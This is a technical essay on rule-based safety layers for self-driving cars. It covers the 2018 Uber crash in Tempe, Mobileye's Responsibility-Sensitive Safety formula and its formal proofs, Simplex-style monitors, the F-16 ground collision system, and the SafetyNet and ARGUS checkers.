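Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The 2018 *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, listed under Urbanism Next, gives the company's aim as reducing erratic behaviour by the vehicle. The NTSB thought a short delay might be technically reasonable in a development system, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected mainly to combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when braking could only soften a crash. Under that rule, the car braked gently when it was certain to hit someone. The delay could also use up the distance the car needed to avoid a crash.

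In Tempe the one-second suppression started 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres left. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 19.3²/18 = 20.7 metres. Brakes need a fraction of a second to reach full force, so if the car had braked immediately, it would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at low speed. When the suppression ended, less than 4 metres remained, and full braking would have cut the speed only from 18 to about 16 metres per second.

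Removing action suppression alone would not have prevented the collision. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Even if it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at 15 to 16 metres per second. After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

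The rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed the brakes were written rules, and they worked as designed. Because the control was deterministic, engineers could have found the problem beforehand, but only if they asked what the car would do if someone appeared in its lane 22 metres ahead.

### What the factory brake might have done

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with City Safety switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle to fit the video. According to the NTSB, the car avoided her in 17 runs because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour). The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so its advantage came mostly from being allowed to brake hard immediately.

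These results are probably too favourable. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly on a road at night. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had found existing pedestrian braking systems weak in the dark. City Safety's stated limits are also lower than its simulated performance. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian at speeds of up to 43 miles an hour, and could slow the car by at most 28. The Uber car was doing almost 44, so the maximum reduction would have left it travelling at about 16 miles an hour, well above the simulated result.

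Physical tests give the simulations some support. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, found that another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The factory brake would therefore very likely have made the impact much slower, but it is less certain that the brake would have prevented it.

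### Why not brake for everything?

Uber was right to worry about false alarms, because braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose another car is following one second behind at 19.3 metres per second, and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. The second car then travels for half a second longer than the gap allows, which is nearly 10 metres, so it hits the first car even if both brake equally hard.

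Real emergencies are also rare, so most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Uber's fleet had driven the 18-kilometre Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 900,000 kilometres in total. One false alarm per 1,000 kilometres would have caused about 900 needless emergency stops on that route alone.

Zoox later had this problem. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by the company's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), a car might brake unexpectedly when a motorcyclist was approaching fast from behind. In Uber's fleet, another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe, although the NTSB does not report how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

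A car can brake moderately while it checks an object, as the proactive planners described earlier would, instead of either making an emergency stop or doing nothing. In Tempe the class assigned to Herzberg kept changing, which was a warning in itself. If the car had slowed by 2 metres per second every second from the moment the class began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have been travelling at about 15 metres per second and been about 31 metres away when she entered its lane. Even within Uber's limits, it could then have stopped in about 27 metres. A taxi that slowed for every doubtful object would irritate its passengers, but drivers behind it could handle gentle slowing far more easily than an emergency stop.

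Regulators now treat emergency braking as a separate function. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes a US rule, adopted in May 2024, that requires new cars by September 2029 to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically. NHTSA's text of the rule also includes a test for false activation.

### The person in the driver's seat

For any emergency beyond the software's limits, Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The car's alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and she turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to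 prevent the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. People are bad at watching for failures in automated systems, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Uber filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the video, even though the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no separate department for operational safety.

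An operator is therefore not independent of the software in the way a second brake can be, because the better the software drives, the less closely the operator is likely to watch it. As a result, this safeguard tends to be weakest when a rare failure comes.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). This partly settles who was answerable, since a court held her responsible for not watching the road, but she had not designed the rules that held back the brakes.

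The NTSB's recommendations concern oversight more than braking. The board asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies that test on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators in each application, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked an association of state vehicle authorities to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

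### A brake that does not need a label

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but the sensors tracked her position until the crash. A simple braking rule needs only an object's position, the car's closing speed and whether the object is in the way. The toy rule described earlier brakes fully when less than 1.5 seconds remain before impact. When Herzberg entered the lane, she was about 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 19.6 metres per second, which left 1.4 seconds. The rule would have triggered whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Braking at 9 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, leaving about 7 metres for the brakes to build up force.

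This is a strong argument for independence, because confusion about what an object is cannot disable such a brake. However, the brake may also stop for a plastic bag. City Safety is a less pure example, because it is designed to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals and so depends partly on recognising them. It was independent of Uber's software because it had its own sensors and program, but darkness could still have made both systems' cameras fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

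One crash of a development system in 2018 cannot show how often a separate brake would save a life or cause a collision. It also doesn't show that a separate brake was the only remedy. Uber ran its September 2018 software on the data from the crash and reported that the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. An emergency brake also acts late and can only slow the car, whereas a checker that replaces the whole trajectory, or a formal rule about safe distances, can intervene sooner.

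Uber eventually used both remedies, improved software and an active Volvo brake. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it dropped action suppression. By then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles an hour. At that speed, a car needs about a third of the stopping distance that the car in Tempe needed.

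## Mobileye's proposal: mathematical safety rules above a learned planner

A rule about safe distances can keep a car out of positions where only emergency braking could prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. They wanted a mathematical proof that a car obeying the rules would never cause a crash, however its engineers built the planner.

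Mobileye wanted a mathematical proof of safety because it thought test driving could not show that a car was safe enough. By its estimates, human driving causes about one death per million hours, and the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show. Mobileye argued that simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a new planner may behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator does not reproduce.

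No proof can show that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore borrowed the duty of care from tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned it into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

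### The gap behind another car

For the first rule, they calculated how far a car must stay behind another one travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars. If the result is negative, d is zero.
- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
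- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking it must expect from the front car.

The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed. The second is the extra distance it covers if it is accelerating, and the third is its braking distance from the resulting higher speed. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking to a stop, which the rear car can also use.

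Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before it brakes, then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 metres per second.

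The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Safe gap (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds | 34.1 |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 or more | 22.0 |
| Front car may brake at 10 | 45.4 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 |

The row for 0.3 seconds uses sample values from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the theory for logicians and software researchers. Hasuo describes b as the hardest comfortable braking. Most cars can brake much harder than 4 on a dry road, so the rear car can usually brake harder than the formula assumes. On a wet road it may not be able to, although the front car can't brake at 8 there either.

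### From two cars to a street

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it may not set off again until the gap is safe.

The proof that this works uses induction to show that each safe moment leads to another. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes too small, it was just large enough an instant before, so the calculation behind d applies and the car can stop or drop back without a collision. Once the car has either stopped or regained a safe gap, the same argument starts again. Engineers therefore don't have to work out whether a harmless-looking move now could force a crash ten minutes later.

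In traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the lowest. If the limit for the car ahead requires braking while the others would allow acceleration, it brakes at the required rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose the rules carefully to make this possible. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

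When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. If both are travelling at 10 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car in its correct lane brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the other at 6, the safe gap is 35.7 metres. Cars also need a safe distance sideways. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which uses RSS to identify critical traffic scenarios for safety testing, counts a situation as dangerous only if two vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are not in danger if there is enough room between them.

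### The planner underneath

These rules don't prescribe how the planner chooses among the moves they allow, so the planner can be a learned component, as Mobileye's is. The company told investors that its simulators can give the planner, which it calls the driving policy, a billion hours of training overnight. Mobileye uses the simulators to train the planner and relies on RSS for the safety claim, so this doesn't contradict the 2017 argument against simulators. A separate vision-language model interprets complicated scenes and guides planning, but Mobileye says that it does not output trajectories and that safety-critical control stays under "formal safety layers".

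Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) quotes the central restriction that the car may issue only commands that keep it in a safe state. At the top decision level, a written rule therefore governs distances to other road users. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to build this. An advanced controller, which may be learned, drives the car while a decision module checks the gap. When the gap becomes too small, the module switches to a simple controller that carries out the proper response as a fallback, and it switches back once the gap is comfortably large again.

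The rules also do not require the car to predict how people will move, which went wrong in Tempe. Mobileye considers such prediction unworkable as a basis for safety, so RSS assumes the worst behaviour that counts as reasonable. If a person were standing in the next lane, the car would need to know how fast she could plausibly step in front of it, regardless of her most likely path.

### What the proof leaves open

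The theorem guarantees that the rear car will not hit the front car, provided that the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse, and that the rear car measures the speeds and the gap correctly and responds as required. Hasuo adds the condition that nothing extraordinary happens, such as a comet bringing the front car to a sudden halt.

Suppose the gap is exactly 40.4 metres and the front driver brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. The front car now stops 5 metres sooner. In the worst case, a rear car that brakes only at 4 hits it at √(2 × 4 × 5) = 6.3 metres per second, about 23 kilometres an hour. The proof is valid, but its assumption that the front car would brake at no more than 8 was false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. They want regulators to choose reasonable values for B and the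 other parameters.

The theorem also doesn't cover perception, so the rules can't help with a vehicle that the car fails to detect. Mobileye deals with perception separately because perception errors are easier to count than errors in driving decisions. Two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but they may disagree on whether the driver should have yielded at a junction.

Mobileye nevertheless believes that a car following the five rules "will never cause an accident", and it has invited outsiders to look for a scenario that such a car couldn't handle. The claim depends on what "cause" means. In the example with the harder braking, the front driver is at fault under the rules, because they allow the front car to brake only up to B. Mobileye's goal of "zero events" for its driving policy should likewise be read as covering only crashes that are the car's fault under RSS and that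 happen while the assumptions hold.

### Proofs checked by machine

In 2022 Hasuo found that researchers had hardly begun to put RSS into formal logic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) did this for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on. It used KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof about a computer-controlled machine in motion, to prove that the safe gaps prevent collisions under the stated assumptions. It also proved that the gaps are as small as possible, since with any shorter gap some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. An engineer who wants cars to follow more closely must therefore defend a different assumption, such as a quicker response.

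Strauss and Mitsch then translated the model into Python code, with a proof that the translation preserves safety. They also derived monitors that raise an alarm when a car departs from the model. In one simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started braking. The monitor detected this, and the proper response at that moment would still have prevented the crash that followed.

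Their work also shows the limits of the guarantee. They left the sideways rules unproved because the lengthwise proofs rely on a car stopping before it reverses, and a car drifting left can start drifting right without stopping. Their physics leaves out tyre friction. The proof about the Python code treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

Writing the argument in formal logic also reveals unstated conditions. The formula is valid only if b is smaller than B. The 2017 paper uses this condition in its proof but omits it from the statement of the result, and even suggests a larger b for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than people. Hasuo calls the condition crucial, and Strauss and Mitsch list it among their requirements. If the two braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at no more than 4, the formula gives a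 safe gap of zero because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car gains on the front car before it starts to brake and for a moment afterwards, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid touching it. A developer could make this error by improving the car's brakes and updating only one of the two values.

Junctions are harder still. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents what it describes as the first formal framework for proving that a control strategy is safe at them. It also separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that the proper response works if the conditions hold, which is fairly easy to prove, and that all the vehicles comply with the rules, which may be false.

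### Primary, guardian and fallback

Since the proof assumes correct measurements, much of the remaining risk lies in perception. In their 2024 slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose reducing this risk with three systems that check one another. The camera, radar and lidar can vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard for the car ahead. But voting doesn't work if each system places the edge of the lane in a different position, and the car needs to know where the lane is to apply RSS.

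Mobileye therefore gives the systems different jobs. The primary system proposes an answer, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. The car uses that answer if it is valid and otherwise uses the answer from the fallback, which here is a second complete system rather than a fixed action such as braking. Mobileye applies the same arrangement to whole trajectories.

The arrangement gives a wrong result only if at least two of the three systems fail. This can happen in three ways: the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer, the primary and the fallback are both wrong, or the guardian rejects a good answer and the fallback's is bad. If each system fails with probability p and the failures are independent, each combination has a probability of about p², so the total is about 3p². Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state as a theorem that the probability of error is of the order of p².

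With p = 0.0001, each system fails once in 10,000 decisions. The combination fails about 3 × 0.0001² = 0.00000003 of the time, or once in 33 million decisions. Developers would thus be able to reach this failure rate by combining three much less reliable systems, without having to build a single system that reliable.

Now suppose that 1% of each system's failures have a common cause that makes all three fail together. This happens with probability 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or once in a million decisions. These failures are more than 30 times as common as all the independent double failures, so they almost entirely determine how safe the combination is. Independent failures would matter more only if common-cause failures made up less than 0.03% of each system's failures. If each system becomes ten times as reliable but 1% of its failures still have a common cause, the combination becomes only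 about ten times as reliable, rather than the hundred times given by the theorem.

The proposal therefore depends on how independent the systems are. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel that each build a full model of the surroundings. Many cars instead merge their sensor data into one model, which leaves no second model to check it against. Mobileye multiplies the two channels' chances of missing an object, which makes the testing practical. Two independent channels that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. Roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving without a failure would support the rate for each channel, and the 2017 paper gives the same order of magnitude.

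Cameras and radar have different weaknesses. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar. But the two channels may share a map, a chip or a source of training labels. The 2024 slides describe a large "teacher" network that trains smaller networks for Mobileye's various products, and if both channels learned from one teacher, they could learn the same mistake. A hundred thousand hours of testing each channel separately would not reveal this. Testers have to look for moments when both channels fail together, but multiplying the channels' failure rates was supposed to spare them from waiting for such rare events.

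### Blameless driving and blocked roads

When Shashua presented RSS in 2017, some people took it for an attempt to avoid liability, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). He replied that the model was meant to settle what "safety" means and whether a driverless car can guarantee it, and that without such a model the cars would "remain a science project". The suspicion has some basis, since Hasuo counts it as a benefit of RSS that a manufacturer would know where its responsibility ends. Clear rules do make it easier to hold someone answerable, because investigators can check after a crash which car broke which rule. But under RSS, a driver who brakes at 10 metres per second squared because a child has run out would be blamed for being hit from behind, and few courts would accept that without further questions.

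A car can also obey the rules and still drive less safely than it could. Following at exactly 40.4 metres is allowed, but leaving 50 metres is safer if the driver ahead brakes harder than expected. The distance rule also gives the front car no duty to the car behind, so a car that brakes hard for a false alarm and gets hit is not to blame. The third and fifth rules partly address these problems. A car may not insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it, and it must avoid a crash if it safely can, whoever is at fault. Even so, the rules set only a minimum, and the planner determines how far the car exceeds it.

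Mobileye has since added a statistical requirement. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that the whole system fail no more often than human drivers do and that it take no unreasonable risks, with the company being open about which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement covers crashes in which the car is not at fault under RSS. It also brings back some of the counting of miles that the 2017 paper's approach was meant to avoid, although it takes far fewer miles to show that a system matches human drivers than to show that it is a thousand times safer.

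More cautious values would obstruct traffic. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, a gap of 40.4 metres lets about 1,590 of them an hour pass along a lane. If every driver left enough room to stop even when the car ahead stopped instantly, the gap would be 65.4 metres and the flow about 1,020 cars an hour. Human drivers would also keep cutting into the longer gaps, and each time the driverless car would have to drop back. *SafetyNet* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for another checker, a rule-based fallback layer that cut simulated collisions by 95% but made passive driving 29.5% more common.

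Mobileye replies that society already makes this trade. On a street lined with parked cars, nobody drives at a crawl, though that would be the safest speed in case a child on an electric bike shot out. The company wants regulators to set the balance, as they do with speed limits. That seems right in principle, because B is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept in exchange for moving traffic. In the meantime, the developer chooses the number, and the proof is valid whether or not that number is cautious.

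### Standards and cars in 2025 and 2026

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, is the closest thing to an official list of assumptions. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must at least consider when they build a safety model such as RSS. According to the working group's page (*WG*), the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee that the whole system is safe, so it has the same gap as the proof.

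A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, describes ways to find and validate values for the assumptions. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, followed in May 2026 and adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) lists eight companies as voting members of the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye. Mobileye's competitors now maintain the standard, which suggests that the practice of writing down assumptions has spread beyond the company that promoted it, even if those competitors don't use Mobileye's formula.

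*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the formula to a new design, in which computers outside the car do some of the processing needed to drive it. A slow connection lengthens the response time, and in the example above each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the safe gap.

Mobileye's own cars have not yet fully tested the theory. In May 2026 the company announced on its *AV Safety* page that the German testing firm TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for Level 4. In July Shashua said that a first commercial robotaxi service, with Volkswagen in Florida, would start by the end of the year, and that Mobileye was "very close to taking out the driver", according to Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots*. Mobileye also plans to run about 100 of its own robotaxis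 in a large American city from 2027, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year*.

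## The SafetyNet experiment: a rule-based checker over a learned planner

Mobileye relied on a proof to keep a learned planner safe. In 2021, engineers at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, tried simpler rules and measured the results. *SafetyNet* describes how they trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving, added a layer of rule-based checks that could overrule it, and tested the combined system in simulation and on the streets of San Francisco.

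### A capable controller and a simple one

SafetyNet resembles an older design, the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha set it out in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation he supervised, explains that it keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divide it into three parts:

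- The high-performance controller runs the machine in normal conditions. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The safe controller is simple enough to verify. It may do no more than bring the machine to a halt.
- The monitor tracks the state of the machine and decides which of the two controllers is in charge.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers therefore first work out the states from which the safe controller can recover. In one test, Nesti and colleagues used a motor to keep a pendulum balanced upright. They calculated a range of angles and speeds from which the simple, safe controller was certain to bring the pendulum back, and let the other controller act only within that range.

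For a car, the range depends mostly on distance. The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 18.75 metres to stop. If 0.3 seconds pass before the safe controller's brakes act, the car travels another 4.5 metres first, so the monitor must switch at least 23.25 metres from a stationary object. If it switches at 20 metres, the car hits the object at about 6 metres per second, even though the safe controller works perfectly. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs another 1.5 metres, because the car may cross the limit just after a check. The review of contingency planning by Zheng and colleagues also requires monitors to allow for delays in sensing, computation and braking.

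The calculation also assumes that the car behaves as its engineers expect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the machine's dynamics and so invalidate the original design. If worn brakes slow a car at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that switches at 23.25 metres still hits the object at almost 9 metres per second.

Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to require a wider margin for handing control back than for taking it away.

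### Written rules that overrule a fighter pilot

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement since 2014, with a human pilot as the capable controller that nobody can verify. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, when a crash is imminent, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then hands control back.

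In one case a student pilot fainted in a hard turn, and his jet fell from more than 3 miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover. By the magazine's account, he had less than four seconds to live when the system levelled the jet.

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
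2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and keep close formation without the system stepping in.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing crashes comes last among the system's priorities, even though it is the system's whole purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. That order makes sense for a system that can overrule a pilot. An unexpected climb during a low-level attack could itself cause a crash, and pilots who experienced several such climbs would probably want the system switched off.

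The system therefore waits until the last instant. The F-16's designers based the wait on the recovery manoeuvre, as the Simplex switching condition requires. Uber's software in Tempe also waited, but for a fixed one second, regardless of the distance the car needed to stop.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those trials were independent, they would support a failure rate of at most about one in 560 with 95% confidence. In service, the system had saved four pilots by 2016, according to Airman Magazine. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020. A Lockheed Martin executive gave the latest total, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. These totals count only successes, so they don't show how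 often the system intervened needlessly or too late. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

This strongly supports letting written rules overrule a more capable controller, but the F-16's task is unusually easy to specify. Hills don't move, a stored map shows where they are, and climbing is nearly always the right response. A car has to detect a person before any rule can protect them, and stopping is sometimes the wrong response.

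### SafetyNet's planner and its checks

SafetyNet's planner receives the output of the car's perception system rather than camera images. This output gives the position, size and type of each road user, now and in the recent past. The planner also receives a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights, the static obstacles and the route. A neural network uses these inputs to calculate how sharply the car should turn and how its acceleration should change at each step. A simple model of a car's motion then converts these values into a trajectory, limiting them to what the car can physically do.

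The engineers trained the network by imitation. They recorded 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, divided it into 25-second scenes, and kept 80 hours for testing. Training reduced the distance between the planner's positions and the human driver's, and penalized sharp turns and jerky acceleration. Skilled drivers seldom drift off course, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover. To make up for this, the engineers also trained the planner on scenes in which they had artificially displaced the car.

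More training data made the planner more accurate, but with diminishing returns. With 5 hours of data, its predicted position four seconds ahead was off by 2.52 metres on average. With 150 hours the error was 1.22 metres, and doubling the data to 300 hours reduced it by only 4 centimetres. Collisions also fell slowly as the data grew, which was a good reason to add a checker instead of recording more driving.

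The checker, which the engineers call the fallback layer, tests every trajectory in three ways. It checks that acceleration, steering and their rates of change stay within limits that come from vehicle tests and are usually tightened for comfort. It checks that the car will not run a red light or stop sign, violate someone's right of way, or leave the drivable surface. It also compares the trajectory with forecasts of where other road users will be, looking for overlaps and for gaps that are too short in distance or time.

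If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If it fails any check, the fallback layer generates alternatives that stay in lane and either hold a speed, hold a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and picks the passing one closest to the planner's trajectory. If the planner cuts a corner too closely, the correction may therefore be small.

A checker of this kind also needs a fallback for when every alternative fails. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a newer design with checked recovery trajectories. If every alternative fails, the car brakes as a last resort, without the assurance of a checked trajectory.

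### What the checks prevented and what they cost

The engineers replayed the test scenes in a simulator, with and without the fallback layer. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | What counted | Planner alone | With checks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Within 5 cm of a road edge, obstacle or road user | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | Within 25 cm of a road user, under 1.5 seconds to collision, or under 1 second behind another | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
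| Uncomfortable braking | Deceleration building up faster than 5 m/s² each second | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | More than 5 m/s slower than the human driver, and behind the human's position | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The planner alone had a collision about every 11 miles, and with the checks the car had one about every 217 miles. Neither rate would be acceptable in a taxi, although the definition of a collision includes brushing past a kerb. Uncomfortable braking also fell, because the fallback layer enforced comfort limits and so rejected many of the planner's jerky trajectories.

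The planner's mistakes were often simple. It cut corners, and it treated large vehicles as if they were car-sized, which in one scene would have led to a collision with a bus. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The engineers traced this failure to the artificial displacements used in training, which were meant to make the planner more robust. The fallback layer caught these mistakes with rules that worked regardless of why the planner had failed.

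Per 1,000 miles, the checks prevented about 87 collisions but added about 63 episodes of passive driving, or roughly 0.7 per collision prevented. For this planner, that tradeoff is clearly worth it. If a better planner had only one collision per 1,000 miles, and the checks still prevented 95% of collisions and added 63 passive episodes, they would add about 66 episodes per collision prevented. The real ratio would probably be lower, because a better planner would fail the checks less often, but engineers can't assume that a checker's benefits and drawbacks stay in proportion as the planner improves.

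After the simulation, the engineers drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for 7.9% of the driving time. The drives show that the design could work in a real car, but 150 miles is too few to measure its safety. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have about an even chance of covering that distance without a collision.

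The paper also describes a failure in simulation. The planner had brought the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic, and the checks allowed this because they set no minimum distance from the line. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance to the side.

The Simplex switching condition is meant to prevent this problem. The fallback layer checked that the current trajectory was acceptable if the forecasts were right, but not that the car would still have a safe alternative if they were wrong. Mobileye's proof gives that guarantee for following distances, under its assumptions, but SafetyNet has no comparable proof. A minimum distance from the line would probably fix this failure but would also make the car more passive on narrow streets.

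### Checkers for end-to-end systems

SafetyNet's figures are now out of date. Its engineers called their planner relatively simple even in 2021, and many developers have since moved to end-to-end systems. Developers still use separate checkers, though, including Waymo. An end-to-end system can still output a trajectory, and a checker can test it even if people can't interpret the stages that produced it.

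In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) added such a checker to three end-to-end systems. The checker predicts the motion of the car and everyone nearby for three seconds, enlarging the space around each to allow for growing uncertainty. It looks for collisions, missed stop signals and cases in which the car is stuck. If the danger persists over several frames, a rule-based driver takes over, plans a way around obstacles and sets a speed. It returns control only after the learned system's proposals have been safe for several consecutive frames.

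In simulation on 220 short routes full of hazards, the checker cut collisions per kilometre by 51% on average. For UniAD, one of the three systems, collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre, and the share of routes it completed without a violation rose from 14% to 40%. The checker warned of 94% of violations, but about a third of its takeovers were unnecessary.

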